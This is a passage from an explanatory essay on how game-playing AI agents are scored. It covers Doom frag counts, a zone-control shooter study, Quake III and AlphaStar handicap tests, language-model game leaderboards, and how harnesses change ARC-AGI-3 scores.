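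It is hard to say how much the items contributed. An agent that explores more finds more items and more enemies, so its item and kill counts can both rise even if the items are useless. The item count also combines armour with health packs, weapons and ammunition. Gunner's 134 items earned it at most 67 points of reward per match, less than 2% of what it earned from kills. A reward this small could still have helped early in training, when kills were rare, but Sun and Zhang didn't test the agents without it.

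Luck in training can also distort comparisons between methods. Adding noisy networks to Gunner (ResNet) appeared to improve everything except suicides, raising items from 87 to 134 and frags from 294 to 312. But when Sun and Zhang trained each version three times from different random starting points, the version without noisy networks averaged 197 frags and full Gunner averaged 165. Full Gunner's results varied more, and its training sometimes produced an unusually good agent. The match table may therefore reflect the particular agents tested more than the methods used to train them.

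### Testing the armour reward by itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding armour, but Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) come closest in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*. They trained agents to kill monsters in ViZDoom's deathmatch scenario, which also has weapons, health and armour to pick up. Some agents were rewarded only for kills, while others also got 0.1 for each hit or pickup. The extra reward helped a little, but the improvement was significant only when the reward was combined with two other techniques: using separate networks for navigation and combat, and making the agent shoot during training whenever an enemy was in its sights. Because hits and all kinds of pickup earned the same bonus, the effect of rewarding armour can't be separated from the effect of rewarding the others.

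Another approach is to adjust the rewards according to the final score. In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained groups of eight Doom agents with rewards for kills and new weapons and penalties for dying or losing armour. Every five million frames, they randomly changed the reward weights and other settings of the weaker agents, and replaced the worst with copies of the best. They judged agents by total kills when training against built-in bots, and by wins when the agents played duels against each other. A high armour penalty among the winners would suggest that the penalty had helped them win, but wouldn't prove it, because the search also changed how fast the agents learned and how much they explored.

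More recent work has mostly addressed other questions. Huang gave all the agents the same rewards, including some for health and ammunition but none for armour, and varied what they saw. Adding labels for walls, enemies and items to the picture raised their average from 15.2 to 19.3 frags on the training map. *Player-1* (2026) tests agents on ten ViZDoom maps and scores the deathmatch by kills alone, with 1 to 10 points per kill depending on the type of enemy. Other maps test survival, with a point for every moment alive and 100 deducted for dying. Because the two skills are scored on separate maps, the results can't show how much survival contributes to kills.

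A fairly simple, direct test would be to train several copies of one agent with a reward for armour and several without it, then enter each in deathmatches on the 2017 map against the same opponents. Researchers would need several copies of each because one training run can turn out much better than another, as happened with Gunner. They should also count the armour each copy collects, since Clyde and F1 show that a reward may not change an agent's behaviour. Playing the matches with and without the ten-second respawn delay would show whether any gain in frags depended on that rule.

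## Controlled matches in which accuracy, kills and winning come apart

In a Doom deathmatch, the bot with the most frags wins by definition. In games where teams win by other means, such as holding ground, researchers can check whether the agents that kill most or shoot best also win. In a 2026 experiment by the games company Electronic Arts and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, the agents with the most kills lost most of their matches. In two other games, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had earlier made agents slower or less accurate to see how well they still played.

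### Two against two for control of a zone

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, built a small shooting game in which two teams of two compete for a zone that appears at a random place in an arena. The first team to spend a total of 8 seconds in the zone wins, and time counts as long as at least one member is inside. Killed players return, but each death halves their team's accumulated time. Health packs restore full health. If neither team has won after 60 seconds, the match is a draw.

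The experiment compared three kinds of agent. The hand-written agent followed a fixed list of priorities: fetch a health pack if badly hurt, then secure the zone, then shoot any visible enemy, then walk towards the zone. The two teammates shared information, so one could guard the zone while the other held it.

The end-to-end agent was a single neural network that learned the whole game by reinforcement learning, first against copies of itself and then against a simple scripted team. Each team member saw only its own surroundings.

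In the third team, the language model Gemma 3 27B read a short description of the match every half second and gave each member one of four jobs: go to the zone, fight, hold the zone or retreat to a health pack. Separate networks, trained by reinforcement learning, carried out the jobs.

Each kind of agent played 1,000 matches against each of the others. In the table, accuracy is the share of shots that hit, and the figures for shots, damage and health packs are per agent per match.

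| | Hand-written | Directed by language model | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against hand-written | n/a | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| Wins against language-model team | 51.5% | n/a | 19.2% |
| Wins against end-to-end team | 72.2% | 67.0% | n/a |
| K/D ratio | 0.41 | 0.90 | 2.07 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 32% | 56% |
| Shots fired | 26 | 81 | 87 |
| Damage dealt | 120 | 135 | 240 |
| Damage taken | 195 | 175 | 130 |
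| Health packs | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

Ranking the agents by K/D ratio would exactly reverse their order by wins. Accuracy doesn't give the right order either, since the least accurate agent came second and won far more often than the end-to-end agent.

Multiplying shots by accuracy gives roughly 25 hits per match for the hand-written agent, 26 for the language-model agent and 49 for the end-to-end agent. The language-model agent was a third as accurate as the hand-written one but fired three times as often, so it did about as much damage. Like Marvin, it had poor accuracy and picked up the most health packs.

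Hösch and colleagues go a little too far in describing the two leading agents as statistically equivalent because the difference between their win rates was not significant. Their p-value (0.103) is consistent with a test on the 979 matches that had a winner. The hand-written agent won 52.6% of those, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49.5% to 55.7%, so the two could be equally good, or the hand-written agent could have a modest advantage.

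### Why the best killers lost

Kills were only a proxy for winning in this game. A kill halved the other team's progress, but a team still had to enter the zone to make its own progress.

Suppose a team always has at least one member in the zone, enemies there do not stop the clock, and the team loses a player every t seconds. Each death halves the team's progress and it then regains t seconds, so its progress just before each death approaches 2t. The team therefore reaches the 8 seconds it needs to win unless its opponents kill a player at least every four seconds. If it lost a player every five seconds, it would win after about 14 seconds, even without killing anyone.

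The end-to-end agent seems to have fought well, but away from the zone. People who played against it in a separate part of the study said it shot from a distance and seldom went to the zone. One noted "them almost never being on objective". The hand-written agent went straight to the zone and often stood still there, which made it easy to hit and probably contributed to its low K/D ratio.

The end-to-end agent's reward function encouraged fighting. The agent earned 0.05 for each point of damage it dealt, lost 0.05 for each point it took and earned 3 for a kill. At the damage levels in the table, that comes to 12 points gained and 6.5 lost per match, before counting kills. It earned 10 points for a win and lost only 1 for a defeat. Being in the zone earned a small reward, but an agent could still do well in training by shooting from a distance and rarely getting hit.

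Hösch and colleagues instead stress coordination, which the end-to-end agent lacked. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the other agents had both information about the whole team and instructions, given as rules or a written prompt, to take the zone. Retraining the end-to-end agent with a larger reward for winning and a smaller one for damage would show how much of its failure came from the reward function.

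The K/D ratios are also not strictly comparable, because the agents faced different opponents. The hand-written agent played half its matches against the end-to-end agent, which was the best of the three at getting kills, while the end-to-end agent never played another end-to-end agent. This exaggerates the gap between their ratios but is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

### A different order against people

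Fifteen people also played against all three kinds of agent, and Hösch and colleagues recorded 90 matches for each kind. The language-model agent won 25.6% of its matches against human teams, the hand-written agent 13.3% and the end-to-end agent 1.1% (one match). The end-to-end agent was still last, but the other two had swapped places.

If the matches were independent, a gap as large as 23 wins to 12 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the same few people played many of the matches, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than that.

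A likely reason is that people learn their opponent's habits. Several participants noticed that the hand-written agent always went for a health pack at the same level of health, and one complained that it repeated its actions. The language-model agent switched between its jobs in more varied ways, and participants found it harder to predict. An opponent that follows fixed rules or has finished its training can't learn to exploit a habit during a match, so being predictable would have hurt the hand-written agent less against the other programs.

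A win rate therefore depends on the opponent pool, as a frag count does, even though it measures winning directly. The hand-written agent may be the better choice against other programs but the worse one against people.

The participants' impressions were also an unreliable guide to winning. On average, they rated the end-to-end agent as challenging as the language-model agent, although the end-to-end agent won one match in 90 and the language-model agent won 23. An opponent that shoots accurately from a distance probably feels difficult to play against even when it is losing.

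### Handicaps in capture the flag

The Electronic Arts experiment compared agents that differed in many ways at once. A handicap test weakens one ability of a single agent, such as its accuracy, and measures how much worse the agent does.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports such tests on agents that played capture the flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams, usually of two players each, try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base after a delay and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more flag captures after five minutes wins.

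The Quake III agents learned from the screen image and the game's points, on maps that changed from match to match. Each agent had its own reward for each of 13 events, including tagging an opponent and capturing a flag. These rewards changed during training, unlike the fixed rewards that designers chose for the end-to-end agent in the Electronic Arts study. As in Petrenko and colleagues' Doom experiments, copies of better agents replaced weaker ones, so rewards that helped agents win tended to spread. The reward for tagging doubled during training, which suggests that tagging helped agents win.

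In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. But the agents also had better control at close range. 80% of their valid tag attempts hit, compared with 48% for humans, and they took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag after a nearby opponent came into view, compared with 559 for humans. Humans saw a sharper picture and had finer controls, and they were better at tagging from a distance. Still, the agents might have won because of their aim and reactions rather than their teamwork or navigation.

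Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy by randomly discarding some of the agents' tags, without retraining the agents. The agents played against Quake III's built-in bots at the middle of five skill levels. When the agents' accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, their chance of winning fell from 100% to 90%. With accuracy similar to humans', they still won more often than humans did against the same bots.

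A second test made the agents slower by randomly discarding their attempts to tag. Normally they took 233 milliseconds on average to tag a newly visible opponent successfully. Raising this to 375 milliseconds made no difference to their chance of winning, but at 448 milliseconds their chance of winning fell to 85%.

The results suggest that accuracy and speed helped the agents but were not the only reasons they won. But the bots were easy opponents, and an agent that normally wins every match can get considerably worse before it starts to lose. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that with human-like accuracy, the agents' average lead in flags was about the same as humans', so accuracy may account for more of their advantage than the win rate suggests. Discarding more than 90% of attempts did not slow the agents any further, so even the slowest were still much faster than humans, who took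 627 milliseconds. However, the agents had never trained with these handicaps, and might have learned to play around them if they had.

A later experiment dealt with some of these problems. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against them, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents tagged about as often as humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Their advantage therefore seems to have come largely from how they handled the flags, although the published summary doesn't include their accuracy.

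People could also beat the original agents without matching their aim. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers won consistently by learning which routes the agents preferred and coordinating their movements to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. The agents' good results therefore depended partly on opponents not having time to study them on a familiar map.

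### AlphaStar and the speed of its actions

Critics of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, worried that win rate was rewarding fast and precise control, when researchers had chosen the game mainly as a test of strategy. This is the reverse of the usual worry about frags, which is that a frag count may give a high rank to a bot that aims poorly.

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and direct many units at once, so the number of actions they can take per minute is important, especially in battle. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each.

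DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributed these wins to better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". It reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

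According to Boing Boing, a critic named Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision. He suspected that it had copied the habit of rapid, needless clicking from the human games it trained on. If so, DeepMind might have been unable to impose a strict limit on its actions, and AlphaStar could have used the looser limit to issue precise commands instead.

Average action rates don't show what the actions were for, so they can't settle the argument. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compares the players' fastest five-second bursts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, where its actions were precise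 and useful.

Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he doubted that any had exceeded 450, not counting needless clicks or actions outside the battle. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds of combat on six occasions. He concluded that speed probably decided AlphaStar's matches, but that this was hard to prove.

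AlphaStar's other advantage in those ten games was that it could see details across the map without moving the game's camera. In January 2019 MaNa beat a version that had to control the camera as humans do. This is weak evidence that the camera advantage decided the earlier matches, because the new version had only half as much training and MaNa found a serious flaw in how it handled its units.

For later matches, DeepMind consulted professional players and set stricter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that used a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. The researchers also tested how AlphaStar's strength depended on the action limit, in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. The table shows the agents'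 Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for each one lost.

| Actions allowed, compared with the normal limit | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the action limit barely weakened AlphaStar. With a tenth of its normal allowance, or about two actions every five seconds, it still rated more than 500 points above the strongest standard built-in bot in the comparison, which was rated 603. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 96% of games against that bot. AlphaStar therefore didn't need speed to beat ordinary programs, though this is weaker evidence about how it would do against professionals, who are much stronger.

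The agents with higher limits did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent more of their training refining the control of individual units and less learning varied strategies. If so, a limit can change what an agent learns as well as take away an advantage.

Under the new limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's public European servers and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players. AlphaStar could therefore reach this level without the bursts of December 2018, but this doesn't show that strategy won the earlier matches, because the later version was trained differently and did not replay the series against MaNa and TLO.

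The limits did not fully match human abilities either. AlphaStar's peak action rates were lower than human players', but the published comparison doesn't separate combat from the rest of the game. Korzekwa objected to the earlier figures for the same reason. Limiting the number of actions also doesn't limit their precision. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a human, but places within it less accurately. They concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches.

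### What a handicap test adds to a profile

A handicap test can show how much a difference between agents' profiles affects an agent's results. In the Electronic Arts study, a language-model agent with 32% accuracy did nearly as well as a hand-written agent with 96%. The hand-written agent may have needed its higher accuracy because it fired only 26 shots per match. With 32% accuracy, it would have landed about 8 hits instead of 25. Researchers could test this by discarding two-thirds of its hits and repeating the 1,000 matches against the language-model agent.

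The result would apply only to that agent and those opponents, as with the Quake III tests. It would also depend on whether the agent could train with the handicap. A test without retraining measures how much the agent currently relies on an ability, while a test with retraining measures how well it can learn to do without it. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss cases where either of two abilities is enough to win. An agent might cope with poor accuracy because it reacts quickly, and with slow reactions because it is accurate, but lose badly with both handicaps.

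The same method could test the explanation for Marvin's win in Doom. Researchers could change the game so that Marvin still picked up armour but got no protection from it, then rerun the 2017 matches with everything else unchanged. This would be more informative than removing armour from the map, which would also stop Marvin from taking armour its rivals could have used. Any fall in Marvin's frag count would measure how much the protection had contributed.

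## Leaderboards for language models: what one game score shows

Several groups now rank language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, by how well they play games. On the 2026 leaderboards, a model's rank can change with the game, the opponents and the software that connects it to the game. This is a reason for caution about treating a score as evidence of a general ability, such as planning. Readers tend to treat it that way because language models, unlike Marvin or AlphaStar, were not built for a particular game.

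### A different order in each game

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, run a leaderboard called Kaggle Game Arena. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models available in February 2026. Eleven models played chess, ten poker and eight Werewolf.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, and each model played white in half of them. On each turn, the model read the position and the moves so far as text and wrote its next move. A model lost the game if it made four illegal attempts in a row. Models were ranked by Elo rating, with the weakest model set to 0.

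In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. The models played every deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, which removed much of the luck. They were ranked by average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. By day, all the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to expel a suspect. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player. The models played 31,472 games, and the ranking used a game-theoretic rating that accounts for the roles each model was assigned.

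| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | did not play |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |
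| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | did not play | did not play |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | did not play |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won. Gemini 3 Pro's chess lead over Gemini 3 Flash was too small to show which was better, and Flash was slightly ahead when games began from 20 popular openings. GPT-5.2's poker win was much clearer, with a 95% confidence interval for its winnings of 40 to 54 big blinds, compared with 22 to 38 for second-placed o3.

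The models' chess ranking was a poor guide to their poker ranking. Across the ten models that played both games, the rank correlation is only 0.16. Across the eight that played all three games, it is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf. None of these correlations is statistically significant with so few models.

### Poker winnings and frags

Of the three scores, poker winnings are the most similar to a frag count. Both add up what an agent takes from its opponents without adjusting for how strong they are, so an agent can rank highly by beating weak opponents by large margins.

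Grok 4, the clearest example, came third by average winnings but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the contest. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that its high average came from large margins against opponents that suited it.

One player's winnings are the other's losses, so the ten averages add up to zero. Four models lost money, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of their combined losses. The winners' order must therefore have depended a good deal on how much each took from GPT-5 mini. If Grok 4 took the average amount, about 95 big blinds per 100 hands, it averaged about 19 against the other eight models. If it took twice as much, it averaged only about 7 against them. Researchers could calculate the true figure from the public hand records.

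GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches and Gemini 3 Flash in 55%, probably because their styles differed. GPT-5 mini raised on 98% of the hands in which it bet first, and Gemini 3 Pro gave up its big blind 44% of the time when an opponent raised, so GPT-5 mini could have won many small pots from it without playing well. Other models challenged GPT-5 mini's raises more often and presumably won large pots when its cards were weak.

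This problem doesn't affect first place. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent, so it would have come first by pairings won as well as by winnings.

The poker results also include a profile of each model's betting. The share of hands in which a model chose to put money in the pot ranged from 55% for Gemini 3 Pro to 96% for GPT-5.2. This share has a rank correlation of 0.54 with winnings, which rises to 0.85 without GPT-5 mini. The other nine models generally won more if they played more hands, but GPT-5 mini lost heavily and finished last despite playing 90% of its hands, the third-highest share.

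### Telling a model what to aim for

The makers of a Doom bot could train it with the contest's scoring in mind. A language model has usually finished training before anyone enters it in a particular contest, so the organisers have to explain the aim in the prompt, the written instructions it receives.

Game Arena prompts models to choose the strongest move in chess. Its poker prompt, written with help from professional players, instructs them to maximise expected value, their average winnings over the long run. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that without this instruction, a model might reasonably play cautiously to protect its money, or play to entertain. In Werewolf, Game Arena prompts models to put their team's victory above their own survival, since a villager may need to die to expose a werewolf.

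These instructions make the scores easier to interpret. Without them, a low score could mean that a model played badly or that it was pursuing a different aim. Some ambiguity remains because models may follow the instructions to different degrees. Gemini 3 Pro's cautious poker could have come from misjudging which hands were worth playing, or from a habit of caution that persisted despite the prompt.

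The organisers also changed the rules of Werewolf to remove a dominant strategy. Under the standard rules, the Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could protect it every night. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles in 500 test games, the villagers won 73% of them. The organisers then stopped the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, made tied votes expel nobody and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The villagers' win rate fell to 57%. The Doom organisers banned crouching for a similar reason.

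### The case against auxiliary statistics

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues recorded several auxiliary statistics for Werewolf but advise against judging models by them, calling them "insufficiently informative and occasionally misleading".

The paper's best argument is that a team sometimes does better by sacrificing a key role, such as the Seer, so a model can score lower on survival because it made a good move. The same objection would apply to praising a Doom bot for a low death count if it stayed alive by avoiding fights.

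Voting statistics have a different weakness, because the final vote is poor evidence of who worked out what. A player who has correctly identified a werewolf may vote for somebody else to hide what it knows, and players tend to agree on a target during the discussion. The score for voting success was close to 1 for every model, and the score for correctly identifying other players' roles was about 0.65 for all of them. The speed and margin of victory hardly varied between models either.

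A statistic that gives every model the same value can't help rank them, but it may correctly show that they are equal in that respect. If the models are equal on all these measures but win at different rates, the difference must come from something nobody has measured yet.

The objection is also weaker for the other two games. In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often a model had to try again after an illegal or badly written move. The Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually needed more than five. Since repeated illegal moves lose the game, the chess rating reflects both how well a model chooses moves and how well it keeps track of the board. The retry count helps separate the two, much as shooting precision and deaths helped explain Marvin's frags.

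Whether an auxiliary statistic is useful depends on how it relates to winning. In chess, fewer illegal moves are always better because an illegal move never helps, but surviving in Werewolf sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

### RTSGameBench: six statistics and five small games

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, take a more favourable view of auxiliary statistics. Their benchmark tests vision-language models, which can read pictures as well as text. The models play *Beyond All Reason*, a free strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a large map. The game pauses while a model decides, so reaction speed, which complicated AlphaStar's results, doesn't affect the outcome.

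Win rate is the main score. Six other statistics describe how an agent played:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Resources gathered | Average income while alive |
| Resources spent | Average spending while alive |
| Army strength | Average value of the combat units the player had while alive |
| Unit quality | Average value of each combat unit produced |
| Enemies destroyed | Value of enemy units and buildings destroyed, divided by time alive |
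| Vision coverage | Share of the map that the player's side could see |

A unit's value is its metal cost plus a sixtieth of its energy cost. Most of the statistics are rates over the time a player was alive, like frags per live minute in Doom. Kim and colleagues explain that with plain totals, a player eliminated early would look weak in every respect. Survival would then affect all six statistics, even though the win rate already accounts for it.

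They then compare the agent with the other players. If x is the agent's figure and y is the average of the other players' figures, the reported value is:

x / (x + y)

A value of 0.5 means that the agent matched the average of the other players. If an agent in a four-player match destroys 20 units of value per minute and its opponents destroy 30, 40 and 50, the opponents' average is 40 and the agent scores 20/(20 + 40), or 0.33. Vision coverage uses the same formula but compares sides instead of individual players, because allies share what they see.

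Kim and colleagues tested eight models in duels, two-against-two matches, three-against-four matches and four-player free-for-alls, at three levels of difficulty. In 55 of the 96 combinations of model and setting, the model won none of its 30 games. Win rate can't rank models that never win, so another measure is needed as well. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won all its duels at the easiest level but only 30% at the hardest. It never won more than 20% of its games in the free-for-all or when its team was outnumbered. Humans using the same controls won at least 70% in every setting.

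The additional statistics may explain why some models lost. In duels at the easiest level, Grok 4.6 matched or beat Gemini 3.7 Flash on resources, army strength and vision, but it won 73% of its games while Gemini won all of them. Grok produced less advanced units and destroyed less. Kim and colleagues infer that an agent also needs strong units and must commit them to battle. But Grok had the same two weaknesses in the two-against-two matches, where both models won 83% of their games, perhaps because an ally made up for Grok's weaknesses.

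The statistics are less good at identifying causes. Kim and colleagues removed parts of the agent's software one at a time and noted that enemies destroyed varied the most of the six statistics, from 0.30 to 0.49, and largely followed the win rate as it fell. But resources gathered matched the win rate's ranking of the six versions slightly better, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, compared with about 0.90 for enemies destroyed. A winning player also destroys more as the enemy collapses, so enemies destroyed may partly be a result of winning.

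An earlier StarCraft II benchmark illustrates the problem with a statistic less closely tied to winning. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the share of a model's decisions that the game could carry out. Against one built-in opponent, a model with 48% valid decisions won 55% of its games, while another with 73% won 45%. The difference in wins is within the margin of error, but the second model's large advantage in valid decisions did not visibly help it win.

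Kim and colleagues also built five mini-games, each emphasising one skill. The table compares win rates in these games and in duels, all at the middle difficulty level.

| Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GLM-5.3 Flash | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet production targets in time | 67% | 83% | 77% | 100% |
| Defend several buildings | 60% | 13% | 47% | 100% |
| Attack a fortified base | 47% | 57% | 37% | 100% |
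| Fight alongside an ally | 40% | 23% | 30% | 80% |
| Survive waves of attackers | 43% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Full duel | 43% | 0% | 13% | 100% |

Grok 4.6 won none of its full duels at this level, yet it was the best of the three models at production and at attacking a base. It did much worse at defending. The mini-games show fairly specifically what it lacked, which its score of zero in duels could not.

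Mini-games also avoid the main objection to auxiliary statistics in Werewolf, because each has its own goal and the model has no larger game to sacrifice it for. Still, they don't isolate skills completely. People who rated the mini-games found that each required its intended skill most but also required the others.

### A kill count for language models

The closest recent equivalent to the Doom tables is in *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which put 14 models into the shared world of a survival game for seven hours. Each model controlled a character that had to eat, make tools, build a shelter and fight monsters in dungeons. The results list kills beside a score that combines progress in survival, combat, building and crafting.

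Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the most kills, with 19. Kimi K3 tied for second with 14 but came 13th of 14 overall. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall winner, came fifth in kills, with 11. It killed two of the game's powerful boss monsters and was the only model to reach the fifth floor of a dungeon, while Kimi K3 never got past the first. A boss and a weak monster each add one to the kill count, just as every opponent adds one to a frag count.

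The rank correlation between kills and the overall score is about 0.5, slightly too low to be statistically significant with 14 models. GPT-6 Astra and MiMo-V2.6-Pro came sixth and seventh without killing anything, largely because they survived well and built shelters. They may have spent their time on other things instead of fighting, so their lack of kills doesn't show that they fight poorly. Each model played only once, so the order could easily change in another run.

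Some designers make kills less important by changing how an agent wins. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its StarCraft II scenarios on classical Chinese stratagems. In one, a stronger force attacks the player's undefended base. The player's seven soldiers are too far away to save it, but if they march on the enemy's base, the attackers turn back to defend it. The scattered attackers are then easier to defeat. An agent that looked for the nearest fight would probably lose.

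### How the harness changes the score

A language model needs a harness to play a game. This is the software that describes the game to the model, stores its past moves and passes on its actions. In RTSGameBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash won between 17% and 100% of its easiest duels, depending on which of four harnesses it used. The range was almost as wide when different models used the best harness, from 20% to 100%.

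In ASIWorld, all 14 models used Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic, and Anthropic's models took the top three places. They may simply have been the best players, but a harness that suited them could also have helped.

The effect is best documented for ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize organisation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

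Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored far lower with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for all models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
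| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories. With the standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then wrote more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

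In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. At the time, the official harness dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long and discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each step.

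ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides have a point. The standard harness tests how well models do with the same limited help, while the adapted one is closer to how people use OpenAI's models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

GPT-6 Astra's result depended on both the harness and the model, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in attributing it to the harness alone. With the standard harness, OpenAI's official score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, so the model itself had improved greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, though that was on the public games rather than the semi-private set ARC Prize used for Astra.

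### Counting actions

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human, not just on how many levels it completes. At the benchmark's launch, critics described the formula as the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. Under that formula, a model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

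Squaring makes the score strict. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored about 48%, even though people can solve every game. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed most levels or that it completed them slowly. Like a frag count, the score combines different aspects of performance in one number, and these two problems call for different improvements.

ARC Prize defends counting actions because a score based only on completion would hide how much trial and error a model needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't reach its high score by trying everything.

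OpenAI points out that models playing ARC-AGI-3 are never told how ARC Prize will score them and can't see their score as they play. A model that explores a puzzle thoroughly before solving it therefore loses marks, even though it had no reason to hurry. Game Arena's organisers chose to state the aim because they thought leaving it out would make the results ambiguous. However, working out what to do without instructions is part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

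When scores are very low, such as GPT-5.5's 0.4%, records of play are more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written correct strategy for each public game, and researchers checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was to notice what an action did, such as rotating an object, but misunderstand the game as a whole. OpenAI's researchers later saw GPT-5.6 Sol struggle in a similar way and traced much of its confusion to the harness. Even someone who reads the records closely can therefore blame a model for a problem with its setup.

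### Whether game scores carry over

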